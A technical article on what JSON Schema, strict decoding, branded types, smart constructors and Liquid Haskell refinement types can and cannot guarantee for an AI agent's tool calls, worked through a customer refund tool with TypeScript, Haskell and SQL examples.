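# Richer Type Systems for AI Agent Tool Interfaces: What They Can Guarantee Beyond JSON Schema

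## Tool calls, JSON Schema and the conditions it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as looking up an order, sending an email or moving money. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured message that names a function and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, checks the message and executes the function.

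For the check to work, the harness needs a description of a proper call, which developers usually write in JSON Schema. Most web services exchange data in JSON, a text format built from names, numbers, strings and lists, and JSON Schema is the standard language for describing the permitted shape of a JSON value. A schema can require that a refund amount be a whole number, but not that the shop still owe the customer that amount. Some programming languages have type systems better suited to such requirements. Some of these systems let a value carry a record of the checks it has passed, and others reject any program that could pay out more than a balance. They were designed for programs, though, and how much they can guarantee when a language model makes the call is a separate question.

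### The path of a call

Take a customer-service agent with the tool `refund(order_id, amount, payment_method)`. Before the model writes anything, the harness collects the tool's name, a description in English and a schema for its arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, it does so by sending a `tools/list` request to the server that hosts the tool, as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out. The definitions then go into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes. At some point in the conversation the model emits the name `refund` and a JSON object such as this one:

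```json
{ "order_id": "ORD-204817", "amount": 5000, "payment_method": "card_4417" }
```

The harness parses the object and forwards it to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the function and returns a result. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model continues.

The server returns errors the same way. MCP separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, which carry a message that the model can use to correct its arguments and try again. The specification's example of a tool execution error is a departure date in the past. The server compares the date with its clock and returns a sentence explaining the problem.

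Declaring a schema does not by itself ensure that the model sees all of it or that anything enforces it. Ola Hungerford, in research-hub's *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, tested six tool definitions on 24 models, with twenty trials for each pairing. Google's interface dropped some of the permitted values before they reached the Gemini models, and two of those models answered with the human-readable titles of the options instead. Neither the TypeScript nor the Python library for MCP faithfully validated inputs against the current version of JSON Schema until the developer added a validator. Effect's *Tool* documents a TypeScript library that generates schemas from a program's own types. The library validates arguments that the developer declared as types, but if a tool comes with a raw JSON Schema, as tools discovered over MCP do, its handler receives an unvalidated value of type `unknown`.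 MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but in practice whoever writes the server has to implement that validation.

### A refund and its seven conditions

Suppose that the order came to 8,000 cents and that the shop has already refunded 3,000 of them. A correct call to `refund` then meets seven conditions:

1. The amount is a positive whole number of cents.
2. The amount is at most the 5,000 cents left.
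3. The order exists and belongs to this customer.
4. The agent verified the customer's identity first.
5. The money goes to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.
6. The customer agreed to this refund.
7. The refund is what the customer wants and needs.

The example is modeled on tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark from the company Sierra that simulates airline and retail customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while making tool calls that change a database. The 2025 successor, tau2-bench, adds a telecom setting in which the simulated customer also has tools.

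### What the schema can state

A careful developer might declare the tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{6}$"
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "description": "Amount in cents"
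      },
      "payment_method": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^(card|giftcard)_[0-9]{4}$"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "payment_method"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The keyword `type` excludes 49.99 and the quoted string "5000" as amounts, and `minimum` excludes zero and negative numbers. A `pattern` is a regular expression that the string must match. The last two lines make all three fields required and forbid any others. `enum` lists the allowed values when only a few make sense. The descriptions are written for the model, and a validator ignores them.

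Larger schemas combine smaller ones. `oneOf` requires a value to match exactly one of several alternatives, and `if`/`then` imposes a requirement only when another part of the value meets a condition. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates both with a bank-transfer tool. The tool's `oneOf` separates the fields of an internal transfer from those of an international wire, and its `if`/`then` requires a compliance code for any amount above 10,000 dollars. Caldeira sent a transfer of 12,500 dollars without the code to two versions of the tool. In the version that mentioned the rule only in a description, the call reached the ledger, which rejected it with the message "transfer rejected". In the other, the validator stopped the call and named the missing field. The agent then copied the code from its prompt and succeeded on the second attempt.

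Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call because a capable model would often have included it. The demonstration therefore illustrates a mechanism and does not measure an error rate. A validator can confirm that the compliance code is present, but the code is a fixed string printed in the schema, so its presence does not show that anyone approved the transfer. As Caldeira notes, the bank has to check for approval in its own systems. The ledger still enforced the rule in both versions.

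The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, loosened `inputSchema` to allow any keyword of JSON Schema 2020-12, the dialect released in December 2020, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026). Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), 2020-12 is the default and every implementation must support it, but tool authors may specify another dialect in a schema's `$schema` field. The Model Context Protocol blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

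### Strict decoding

A validator rejects a bad call after the model has written it. The large providers also offer a "strict" mode, which keeps the model from writing most malformed calls in the first place. A language model produces one token (a word, a fragment of a word or a few characters) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability p(t) to every token t in its vocabulary, and the decoder draws one. In strict mode the provider compiles the schema into a grammar, and at each step the grammar determines the set A of tokens that can still lead to a valid output. The decoder gives every token outside A a probability of zero and rescales the others:

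p′(t) = p(t) / P(A) for t in A, where P(A) is the sum of p over all tokens in A.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a number of passengers. Without strict mode, the model might supply the string "two" or "2", but with it the function always receives the number 2. In the formula, strict decoding divides the probability of every permitted token by the same quantity, so the odds between any two permitted tokens stay the same. If 8 is more probable than 5 as the first digit of the refund, and the schema permits both, 8 is still more probable under strict decoding.

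Providers enforce only part of JSON Schema in this way, and which part varies by provider. The table draws on OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

| Feature | OpenAI strict mode | Anthropic strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| `type`, `required` | yes | yes |
| `enum` | yes | yes, except for capitalization |
| `minimum`, `maximum`, `multipleOf` | yes, but not for fine-tuned models | no: the API returns an error |
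| `pattern` | yes, but not for fine-tuned models | simple expressions only |
| `minItems` | yes, but not for fine-tuned models | only the values 0 and 1 |
| `anyOf` | yes, but not at the top level | yes |
| `oneOf`, `if`/`then` | not among the supported features | not among the supported features |
| Optional fields | no: the developer allows `null` instead | up to 24 across all strict schemas |

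The row for `minimum` matters most for the refund. OpenAI's decoder can enforce the whole of condition 1. Anthropic's can enforce that the amount is an integer but not that it is positive, and a developer who submits the schema above in strict mode gets an error. Anthropic's own flight-search example works around this by listing the permitted passenger numbers from 1 to 10 as an `enum`, but that would be impractical for amounts in cents. For money, it is better to declare the amount as a string with the pattern `^[1-9][0-9]*$` and have the harness convert it. For structured replies, as opposed to tool calls, Anthropic's helper libraries mostly strip `minimum` and similar constraints from the schema before sending it, and the Python helper then checks the finished reply against them.

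So an MCP server may declare a schema that a provider will not enforce or even accept. According to research-hub, Anthropic's API and OpenAI's older chat endpoint both rejected a tool with `oneOf` at the top level. Strict mode's guarantee has exceptions even for the keywords it covers. A reply that hits the token limit may break off partway through the JSON, and a safety refusal need not follow the schema. Anthropic also warns that its models may return an `enum` value with different capitalization, without any error, so a harness should ignore case when comparing the value with its list.

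### What the schema leaves out

The refund schema guarantees condition 1 if the decoder or a validator enforces `minimum`. But only the description specifies that the amount is in cents, so if a model writes 50 for a fifty-dollar refund, the call is valid and the customer gets fifty cents.

JSON Schema cannot express condition 2. The value of `maximum` is a constant that the developer writes into the schema, and no standard keyword checks that one field is smaller than another. (The validator library Ajv offers one as an extension.) Adding the remaining balance as an argument would help little anyway, because the model would supply both numbers. The 5,000-cent figure is in the shop's database, which no keyword can read. No keyword can read a clock either, which is why the departure date in MCP's example needed server code.

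A harness could partly enforce the refund limit by writing a new schema for each turn, with `"maximum": 5000` filled in from the database. This works as long as the harness already knows which order is involved and nobody else refunds part of it in the meantime. The real check is the harness's balance lookup, and the schema only contains the result. MCP leaves servers little room to use this technique, because the tools they list may change over time but must not vary between connections or as a side effect of earlier requests.

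The order number raises a similar problem. `ORD-999999` fits the pattern even if no such order exists or the order belongs to someone else. MCP's guidance on handles, the identifiers a server issues, also applies here. A handle "is a name, not a capability", and an authenticated server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it.

A schema can't express condition 4, because the condition concerns an earlier event and a schema describes a single JSON value. MCP doesn't supply the history either, since its July version removed sessions and a server must now treat each request independently (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If one call depends on an earlier one, the earlier call returns an identifier and the model copies it into the later call. A shop could therefore make a `verification_id` compulsory in the refund tool, but the schema would accept any string of the right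 form, including one that the model made up. Only a lookup on the server would show whether the identifier was real.

For condition 5, the developer can replace the free-form `payment_method` with an `enum` with two values, `original` and `gift_card`, so the model can no longer name somebody else's card. The harness still has to look up the original payment method and check whether the customer has a gift card.

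Requiring a field `customer_agreed` to equal `true` does not establish the customer's agreement (condition 6). Under strict decoding, the grammar permits no other value in that field, so any refund call the model completes will contain `true`, which falsely records agreement if the customer gave none. A confirmation step outside the model is better because the evidence comes from a person's action, which the model's JSON cannot supply. MCP recommends such a step for sensitive operations, and Effect lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval before it runs.

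Unlike the other conditions, condition 7 can't be checked by looking up the answer in a database. A customer who asks for a refund may be better off with a replacement, or may have misread the bill, so a refund call could meet the first six conditions and still be a mistake.

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *structural validity*, where an output parses and conforms to its schema, from *task-specific correctness*, where it agrees with the facts of the case. The paper's automated scoring flagged many outputs that were structurally valid but apparently wrong.

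### Checking programs and checking calls

A *precondition* is a condition that must hold before an operation runs. Conditions 2 to 7 are *semantic* preconditions because they concern the call's meaning or circumstances, not just its shape. A *specification* formally states what a call, or a sequence of calls, must satisfy. For the refund, it might include the formula 0 < amount ≤ total − refunded and the rule that a successful identity check precedes every refund, but condition 7 has no obvious formula.

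A *runtime check* tests a precondition against actual values while the program runs. For example, the harness fetches the balance and stops if the amount exceeds it. Such a check can use any fact the program can look up, but it protects only the code paths where a programmer remembered to add it. A second refund function, written later, may lack it. A *static check* examines the program text before the program runs, as when a compiler rejects a string where a function expects an integer. It covers every run of the program, including those no tester thought of, but it must work without knowing the values.

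Most type systems check code statically, before it runs, and require the caller to establish a function's preconditions. If `refund` requires an amount within the balance, the compiler checks each call to `refund` and rejects code that doesn't establish that condition. A programmer then has to fix the code.

When the caller is a language model, there is no calling code for the compiler to inspect. The model chooses the amount, 5000 or 8000, in each conversation, after the program has been compiled. The model is a program too, but no type checker can derive from its billions of numerical weights that the amount will stay within the balance. The program therefore has to check the model's arguments before relying on them, as it would check text that a stranger typed into a web form.

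That leaves two kinds of code that a type system can check. The first is the harness, where a compiler can check that every path from the incoming JSON to the payment goes through the necessary runtime checks. The second is any program the model writes in place of a single call, which a type checker can examine before it runs, or even while the model is writing it.

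## Branded types and smart constructors: recording that a check was made

In a typical harness, one function checks that an order belongs to the customer, and another, often in a different file, pays the refund. If both handle the order as a string, the compiler cannot distinguish an order number the harness has looked up from one the model has just written. Branded types and smart constructors let a developer assign different types to these two kinds of order number, so that the payment function accepts only those the harness has looked up. Both techniques work in TypeScript, the typed variant of JavaScript, without special tools.

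### Labels and checks

TypeScript compares types by structure, so it treats two types with the same contents as interchangeable. Effect's *Advanced Usage* gives the example of `UserId` and `Username`, both aliases for `string`. The compiler lets a programmer pass a username to a function that looks up users by ID. Similarly, if a refund function takes an order ID and a customer ID as strings, a caller can swap the two by mistake and the program still compiles.

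A *branded type* has the same contents as another type but a distinct name, so the compiler keeps the two apart. In TypeScript, the developer adds a property that exists only for the compiler:

```ts
declare const brand: unique symbol;
type OrderId = string & { readonly [brand]: "OrderId" };
type CustomerId = string & { readonly [brand]: "CustomerId" };
```

The `&` combines two types, so an `OrderId` is typed as a string that also has the invented property. No real string has this property, and it doesn't appear in the compiled program. If a function expects an `OrderId`, the compiler rejects a `CustomerId` or an ordinary string.

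A brand alone does not show that anyone checked the value. Zod, a TypeScript validation library, documents its brands as a "static-only construct". In Effect's *Schema*, `brand` changes the type without adding a runtime check, so a developer who also wants the check uses `fromBrand`.

A *smart constructor* is the only function allowed to create values of a type, and it checks a condition before creating one. It has little to do with the constructors of object-oriented classes. *Type Driven Development* (2026) describes it as a function that makes a thing but might fail, and contrasts it with a one-line function that parses a JSON string and asserts that the result has the type `MyType`. That function's signature doesn't show that parsing can fail or that the result is never checked. With a smart constructor, any code that holds a value of the type can rely on the check having succeeded.

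### An order that only a lookup can create

For condition 3, that the order exists and belongs to this customer, the check is a database query:

```ts
// orders.ts
declare const owned: unique symbol;

export type OwnedOrder = {
  readonly id: string;
  readonly customerId: CustomerId;
  readonly [owned]: true;
};

export async function findOwnedOrder(
  id: string,
  customer: CustomerId
): Promise<OwnedOrder | null> {
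  const row = await db.findOrder({ id, customerId: customer });
  return row ? (row as OwnedOrder) : null;
}
```

The file does not export the symbol `owned`, so code elsewhere cannot write out an object with that property. The payment function, `payRefund`, takes an `OwnedOrder` where it might have taken a string. The code that handles the model's tool call then looks like this:

```ts
const args = RefundArgs.parse(call.arguments);
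const order = await findOwnedOrder(args.order_id, session.customerId);
if (order === null) return toolError("This customer has no such order.");
await payRefund(order, args.amount);
```

If a programmer deletes the lookup and passes `args.order_id` to `payRefund`, the compiler reports an error, because a string is not an `OwnedOrder`. Deleting the third line also causes an error under TypeScript's strict settings, because `order` might be `null`. Every refund that goes through `payRefund` therefore follows a successful lookup, including refunds from functions added later. A programmer can still bypass `payRefund` by calling the card company's library directly, so the harness should prevent other files from using that library.

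The customer ID comes from the session, which the harness controls. If the model supplied it as a fourth argument, the lookup would confirm only that the order belongs to the customer the model named.

### King's argument, and her objection to it

Much of the reasoning behind this design comes from two essays by the Haskell programmer Alexis King. *Parse, don't validate* (King, 2019) begins with `head`, a function that returns the first element of a list. An empty list has no first element, so one fix is to let `head` return "nothing" in that case. But a program that has already checked that the list is not empty must then still handle "nothing", in a branch that the programmer believes can never run. If somebody removes the earlier check, that branch can run.

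King prefers to change the input type. The new `head` accepts only a `NonEmpty` list, a type made of one element plus a possibly empty list of others. The program converts its ordinary list once, where the data comes in, and only that conversion can fail.

King calls this conversion "parsing". A validator performs the same check but returns no information, so a programmer can delete the call and the program still compiles. A parser returns a value that the rest of the program needs. In the refund example, `findOwnedOrder` is a parser, while a function `assertOwned(orderId, customer)` that only throws an error would be a validator.

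Parsing first also keeps a program from acting on half-checked input. Security researchers call scattering checks among actions "shotgun parsing". A refund handler written this way might credit a gift card before checking that the order belongs to the customer, then have to take the money back if the check fails.

A year later, King (2020) raised the objection in *Names are not type safety*, which examines Haskell's `newtype`, a way to wrap an existing type in a new name, much as a brand does. A programmer can define a type for the whole numbers from 1 to 5 by listing five cases, which makes a 6 impossible to write. Alternatively, the programmer can wrap an integer and add a smart constructor that tests the range. The compiler still treats the wrapped value as an integer, so any function that unwraps it needs a branch for all the other integers. The restriction to 1 through 5 depends entirely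 on the module that hides the constructor.

King compares such wrapped values to tokens that a module issues and later redeems. A mistake in the module can produce bad tokens that the rest of the program accepts as valid. Outside code can sometimes forge them too. In King's example, one innocuous line makes the Haskell compiler generate conversion code for a wrapped `NonEmpty` list, and any other module can then use that code to build an empty list of that type. King advises keeping the trusted module small, auditing every change to it, and preferring types of the first kind wherever they are practical, especially in application code, where constant changes weaken the boundaries.

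The refund has a use for both kinds. For condition 5, the developer can list the permitted destinations:

```ts
type Destination =
  | { kind: "original" }
  | { kind: "gift_card"; card: OwnedGiftCard };
```

Like an `enum` in the schema, this type cannot represent a stranger's credit card. But whether an order belongs to a customer is a fact in the shop's database, which the type's fields alone cannot guarantee. `OwnedOrder` and the `OwnedGiftCard` inside `Destination` are therefore types of King's weaker kind. The 2019 essay already recommended using a smart constructor to "fake" a parser in such cases, where a more exact type is impractical.

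So the objection does not defeat the design, but it does mean reviewers should check `findOwnedOrder` carefully. If someone drops `customerId` from its query, the harness still compiles, but the type no longer guarantees that the customer owns the order. A test that requests another customer's order would catch the mistake.

### Forged evidence

TypeScript protects the boundary less well than Haskell does. A Haskell module that hides its constructor prevents ordinary code in other modules from converting a value to the wrapped type. In TypeScript, any file can use a *cast*, such as `value as OwnedOrder`, to make the compiler accept the type without checking. Creating a branded value requires one such cast inside the constructor. *Branded Types in TypeScript* recommends confining this cast to a single function with the deliberately alarming name `unsafeBrand`.

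Forgery does not even take a cast. The standard function `JSON.parse` returns a value of type `any`, which switches type checking off, so this line compiles:

```ts
const order: OwnedOrder = JSON.parse(text);
```

Since a model's arguments arrive as JSON, a programmer could easily write this by accident. Teams can configure a linter, a program that scans source code for forbidden patterns, to reject both the cast and the unchecked use of `any`. They can also have `orders.ts` keep a private record of the objects it has issued and have `payRefund` refuse any other object at runtime.

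Google has used both kinds of defense against cross-site scripting, an attack that puts a script into a web page through text such as a comment. Its engineers created types such as `SafeHtml`, whose constructors neutralize dangerous text, and wrote replacements for the browser functions that insert raw strings into a page. The replacements accept only those types, and a compile-time checker rejects calls to the original functions. Christoph Kern and colleagues at Google reported in 2021 that cross-site scripting vulnerabilities became less common in the company's code over a two-year deployment. The decline cannot be attributed to the types alone, because the program also included the checker and engineers who helped other teams convert their code.

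Trusted Types, a related browser feature, adds a check at runtime. Once a site turns it on, the browser refuses plain strings at the dangerous functions and inspects the object itself, so a cast in the source code does not help an attacker. The refund tool is similar because many pieces of code lead to a few dangerous functions. It is harder in one respect, because the facts about an order can change at any time, while the safety of a piece of HTML depends mostly on its text, which does not change.

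### Evidence about one particular customer

The type `OwnedOrder` records that an order belongs to a customer, but not which one. This is harmless while the harness handles one customer at a time. But if an agent is settling a dispute between a buyer and the person who received the order as a gift, the harness handles two customers, and a function `refundToGiftCard(customer, order)` would accept the recipient's account together with the buyer's order.

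In *Ghosts of Departed Proofs (Functional Pearl)*, Noonan (2018) developed a technique for tying evidence to one particular value. One example is a lookup in a map, a table that assigns a value to each key. Normally a lookup may return nothing, because the key may be missing. Noonan found more than 2,000 places in Haskell's public package archive where programmers followed a lookup with a function that crashes if it gets nothing. Many of them presumably knew the key was there but had no way to tell the compiler.

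In Noonan's version, each map's set of keys has an invisible name, `ks`, which exists only in the types. Two functions use it, shown here with more descriptive type names than the paper's:

```haskell
member :: key -> NamedMap ks key value -> Maybe (KeyIn ks key)
lookup :: KeyIn ks key -> NamedMap ks key value -> value
```

The function `member` searches the map for a key. If the key is present, `member` returns it with the type `KeyIn ks key`, which marks it as known to be in the set `ks`. The function `lookup` accepts that key only with a map that has the same `ks`, so it always returns a value. The compiler removes the names, so they add no run-time overhead.

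The guarantee depends on who chooses the names. Noonan gives the example of a function that merges two sorted lists and requires both to have the same ordering. A programmer who can choose names freely can call two opposite orderings "Simon", and the merge then compiles but produces 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. The library prevents this by not letting callers choose names. Instead, the caller supplies a function that must work for any name, and the library runs it on the named value. The compiler then treats the names from two separate calls as different.

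With a customer in place of the map and an order in place of the key, the technique carries over to TypeScript fairly well:

```ts
declare const who: unique symbol;
type Tag<C> = { readonly [who]: (c: C) => C };
type Customer<C> = { readonly customerId: string } & Tag<C>;
type OwnedOrder<C> = { readonly orderId: string } & Tag<C>;

declare function withCustomer<R>(
  session: Session,
  body: <C>(customer: Customer<C>) => Promise<R>
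): Promise<R>;

declare function findOwnedOrder<C>(
  customer: Customer<C>, id: string
): Promise<OwnedOrder<C> | null>;

declare function refundToGiftCard<C>(
  customer: Customer<C>, order: OwnedOrder<C>, amount: number
): Promise<void>;
```

Here `C` is the invisible name. Each call to `withCustomer` introduces a new one, and `refundToGiftCard` requires the customer and the order to share it. The function type in `Tag` makes the compiler require an exact match. Passing the recipient's account with the buyer's order is now a compile-time error, which is the closest these types come to expressing that an order belongs to a particular customer. Code can still use casts or `any` to produce a tagged value without the check.

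All of this makes code harder to read, and it is unclear how often the benefit is worth it. On a Haskell mailing list in 2022, Norman Ramsey raised the idea of using Noonan's technique inside GHC, the main Haskell compiler. One correspondent had tried once or twice to add static checks to GHC and replied that, in their experience, it took a lot of effort for little benefit. They had not tried Noonan's technique. A harness that serves one customer per conversation can probably make do with the simpler `OwnedOrder` and a customer ID from the session.

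### What the model sees

Developers often define a tool's arguments once, in a library such as Zod or Effect, and generate the JSON Schema from that definition. The conversion drops brands, so they don't reach the model. A Zod brand has no runtime part to convert, and by default it applies only to the output of parsing, so the input type remains a plain string. Effect omits brands when it represents a schema as data, so a developer who rebuilds the schema from that data has to add them again.

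Conversion to JSON Schema can also lose custom predicates. Zod's *JSON Schema* lists the types that have no counterpart, such as dates, transformations and custom types. By default, Zod throws an error for these types, but developers can have it substitute `{}`, a schema that permits anything. Predicates added with `.refine()` are not on the list, and they vanish without an error. Tessl's *JSON Schema*, a third-party guide to Zod, gives the example of a password that must have at least 8 characters and contain a capital letter. The exported schema keeps the minimum length but drops the capital-letter rule. A `pattern` could have expressed that rule, but the developer wrote it as a JavaScript function, and the converter does not translate arbitrary functions into schema keywords. Mintlify's *JSON Schema*, another guide, also warns that conversion loses custom refinements.

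Effect's *Schema to JSON Schema* calls the conversion "best-effort". If a custom filter has a JSON Schema equivalent, a developer can write it by hand and attach it to the filter. Even a built-in check may become weaker when exported. Effect exports a minimum length of 3 as a minimum of 2, because JavaScript counts many emoji as two units and JSON Schema counts them as one character. The looser bound ensures that the exported schema never rejects a string that Effect would accept.

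The harness still enforces the lost rules because it parses the arguments of each returned call with the original definition, including its predicates. Effect also labels each failure by whether it arose in the parameters, the tool's own code or its result. But the model doesn't see the lost rules, so developers should repeat them in the tool's description. Otherwise, failed calls will be the model's only source of information about them.

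A developer can also put the lookup inside the parser. Zod documents a transformation that takes an ID and fetches the matching user from a database, and a harness could build a similar one for the orders in each session. The handler then receives an order instead of an ID string. The developer must export the schema's input side, which describes a plain string. In that mode, Zod omits `additionalProperties: false` unless the developer declared the object as strict, so the exported schema may also allow extra fields.

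Evidence cannot pass through the model, whichever library is used. Suppose an earlier tool, `list_orders`, looked up the customer's orders. The harness held an `OwnedOrder` for each one but sent the model only text. When the model writes `ORD-204817` two turns later, nothing in that string shows whether it came from the list, so the harness has to rebuild the evidence with another lookup.

It could instead store each `OwnedOrder` in its own memory and give the model a short random handle for it. The handle leads back to the original evidence, but that evidence may be several minutes old by the time the model uses the handle. Whether handles reduce model errors is a separate, empirical question.

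### When the order changes after the check

Suppose the harness has a second type, `RefundableAmount`, whose smart constructor compares the amount with the remaining balance. At 10:00 the constructor finds 5,000 cents left on an 8,000-cent order and creates a `RefundableAmount` of 5,000. The agent asks the customer to confirm. At 10:02 an employee refunds 2,000 cents on the same order by phone. At 10:03 the customer clicks "yes" and the harness pays out 5,000. The shop has now refunded 10,000 cents on an order of 8,000.

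Every type in this program is correct and every check ran, but the value records that the amount was within the balance at 10:00, and the payment happened at 10:03. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. Proving the comparison with a solver, as refinement types do, would not have helped, because the proof would also have been about the 10:00 balance. The gap is longer with agents than in most software, because a model may take several turns and a person may take minutes to confirm.

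Noonan's paper covers a simpler kind of change. Inserting a key into a map produces a new map with a new name, and the library supplies a function that converts evidence about the old map into evidence about the new one. This works because a Haskell map never changes, so everything known about the old map remains true. A database row, however, changes in place, and the program that the employee used may share no types with the harness.

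The standard remedy is to check and act in one *transaction*, a group of database operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all. For the balance, a single statement is enough:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 5000
WHERE id = 'ORD-204817'
  AND customer_id = 'C-311'
  AND refunded + 5000 <= total;
```

The database checks the amount and updates it in a single step. After the employee's refund, `refunded` is 5,000, and another 5,000 would exceed the total of 8,000. No row matches, so nothing changes, and the harness reports to the model that the refund failed.

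A developer can also use types to tag evidence with the transaction that produced it, just as `OwnedOrder<C>` is tagged with the customer. Noonan traces the idea to an older Haskell feature in which a tag names a region of memory and the compiler keeps code from using references to that region anywhere else. With a tag for each transaction, the compiler rejects code that reads the balance in one transaction and records the refund in another. But the tag does not make the database lock the row. Under weaker isolation settings, two transactions can both read a balance of 5,000 and both pay it out, unless the first read locks the row or the update repeats the comparison, as the statement above does.

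A transaction also covers only the shop's own database. The money moves through the card company's systems, where the shop cannot roll back a payment. If the payment request times out, the shop does not know whether the customer received the money. Shops usually record the refund as pending inside the transaction, then send the request with a unique key so that the card company ignores any repeat. This makes retries safe, but the records in the two systems may still differ for a while.

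The transaction also cannot renew the customer's consent. At 10:03 the customer agreed to a refund of 5,000 cents, but only 3,000 remain. The customer never confirmed a refund of 3,000, so the agent has to ask again before the harness pays it.

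## Refinement types and the evidence from Liquid Haskell

The compiler does not check whether a smart constructor tests the right condition. Suppose the constructor for `RefundableAmount` compares the amount with the order's total of 8,000 cents instead of the 5,000 cents left to refund. The harness still compiles, and a refund of 6,000 cents gets the type `RefundableAmount`. A *refinement type* is an ordinary type with a logical condition that all its values must satisfy. When the type includes the refund limit, a checker can determine whether the constructor's comparison enforces it, and would reject this one.

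Much of the practical evidence on refinement types comes from Liquid Haskell, a plugin for the Haskell compiler GHC. Programmers write refinement types in special comments, which GHC ignores and the plugin checks.

### From types to formulas

Vazou, Seidel and Jhala (2014), in *From Safety To Termination And Back*, begin with two small refinements of the integers:

```haskell
type Pos = {v:Int | v > 0}
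type Nat = {v:Int | v >= 0}
```

The variable `v` stands for the value itself. Division by zero crashes a program, so their division function accepts only a divisor of type `Pos`. Now take a function that receives two numbers x and y of type `Nat` and divides x by y. The checker has to decide whether every value that y can have belongs to `Pos`. In other words, it asks whether one type is a *subtype* of the other, and the answer depends on whether one condition implies the other:

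(x ≥ 0) ∧ (y ≥ 0) ∧ (v = y) ⇒ (v > 0)

The implication fails when y is 0, so the checker rejects the function. If the function divides by y + 1 instead, the formula becomes

(x ≥ 0) ∧ (y ≥ 0) ∧ (v = y + 1) ⇒ (v > 0)

which holds for all integers, and the checker accepts it. Programmers call such a formula a *verification condition*. Rothgang, Peyrot and colleagues (2026), in *Lava*, state the general rule. For an ordinary type B, `{v:B | p}` is a subtype of `{v:B | q}` if p implies q, given everything the checker knows about the variables in scope.

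Liquid Haskell passes each verification condition to an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. The solver looks for values that make the condition false. If there are none, the code is safe for every input.

### A refund of 4,000 cents and one of 6,000

Condition 2 limits the refund to the balance left on the order. In Liquid Haskell, leaving out the payment method, a developer can write it like this:

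```haskell
{-@ data Order = Order { total :: Nat, refunded :: Nat } @-}
data Order = Order { total :: Int, refunded :: Int }

{-@ refund :: o:Order
           -> {v:Int | 0 < v && v <= total o - refunded o}
           -> IO () @-}
```

The signature names the first argument `o`, so the type of the second argument can refer to it. The limit can therefore depend on the order, whereas JSON Schema's `maximum` must be a constant.

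Consider the call `refund (Order 8000 3000) 4000`. The checker knows both fields of the order and the amount, and it has to establish the condition in the signature:

(total o = 8000) ∧ (refunded o = 3000) ∧ (v = 4000) ⇒ (0 < v) ∧ (v ≤ total o − refunded o)

Substituting the numbers leaves 0 < 4000 and 4000 ≤ 5000. Both are true, so no values can make the formula false, and the program compiles. For a refund of 6,000 cents, the formula is the same except that v = 6000. The second part becomes 6000 ≤ 5000, which is false, so the implication fails and the programmer gets an error at compile time.

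### An amount that arrives at run time

In a real harness, the amount comes from the model and the order from a database, so all the checker knows about `amount` is that it is an integer. The verification condition for a bare call `refund order amount` therefore fails, since `amount` could be −1 or a million. The programmer has to add a test:

```haskell
handleRefund order amount =
  if 0 < amount && amount <= total order - refunded order
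    then refund order amount
    else toolError "Amount must be positive and within the balance."
```

As Peña (2017), in *An Introduction to Liquid Haskell*, explains, the checker adds the condition of an `if` to the known facts in the `then` branch, and its negation in the `else` branch. The call to `refund` now has this verification condition, with o for the order:

(0 < amount) ∧ (amount ≤ total o − refunded o) ∧ (v = amount) ⇒ (0 < v) ∧ (v ≤ total o − refunded o)

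It holds whatever the numbers are. When the model asks for 6,000 cents, the harness takes the `else` branch and returns an error.

The runtime test is still the only thing that stops the 6,000-cent refund. The solver's proof covers the code around the test. If someone deletes the test, the harness no longer compiles, as with a smart constructor. The harness also fails to compile if someone weakens the test to `amount <= total order`, a mistake that a brand can't detect. The weaker test would allow a refund of 6,000 cents on an order with a total of 8,000 and earlier refunds of 3,000, which breaks the condition.

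The solver can also derive facts that the code never tested. Once the harness has checked that an amount fits within the balance, the solver can prove that any smaller positive amount fits too. With a branded `RefundableAmount`, the programmer would have to run the constructor again or add another trusted function.

### Keeping the checking automatic

Liquid Haskell restricts its conditions to a *decidable* logic, meaning an algorithm can determine whether any formula is true. Without that restriction, the solver might run forever or fail to prove a true condition. Peña lists what SMT solvers can handle, including the logical connectives, linear arithmetic, arrays and algebraic data types. The refund limit uses only subtraction and comparison, which linear arithmetic covers. A limit of unit price times the number of items returned would be harder, because it multiplies two unknowns. Vazou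 and colleagues ran into this problem and had to add assumptions about multiplication by hand, such as that the order of the factors does not matter.

Writing a refinement for every intermediate variable would be tedious. Usually programmers annotate only the functions, and Liquid Haskell infers the rest from a stock of condition fragments called *qualifiers*, most of which it extracts from the programmer's own signatures. Suppose that the harness works out the largest refund the agent can offer, where both `asked` and `left` are known to be positive:

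```haskell
offer = if asked <= left then asked else left
```

From the fragments 0 < v, v ≤ ★ and ★ ≤ v, the checker makes candidates by replacing the star with variables in scope. That gives five conditions on `offer`:

- 0 < v
- v ≤ asked
- v ≤ left
- asked ≤ v
- left ≤ v

In the procedure Peña describes, the checker starts with all five and drops any that the code can violate. The fourth fails when the customer asks for more than is left, and the fifth when the customer asks for less. The remaining three imply that `offer` is positive and within the balance, so the harness can pass it to `refund` without a further test. The checker joins inferred conditions only with "and", so it could not infer that `offer` equals either `asked` or `left`. A programmer who needed that fact would have to write it down.

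*Measures* extend the logic to data structures. A measure is a Haskell function that the programmer makes available inside refinements. If the shop stores past refunds as a list, a measure can add them up:

```haskell
{-@ measure paid @-}
paid :: [Int] -> Int
paid []     = 0
paid (r:rs) = r + paid rs
```

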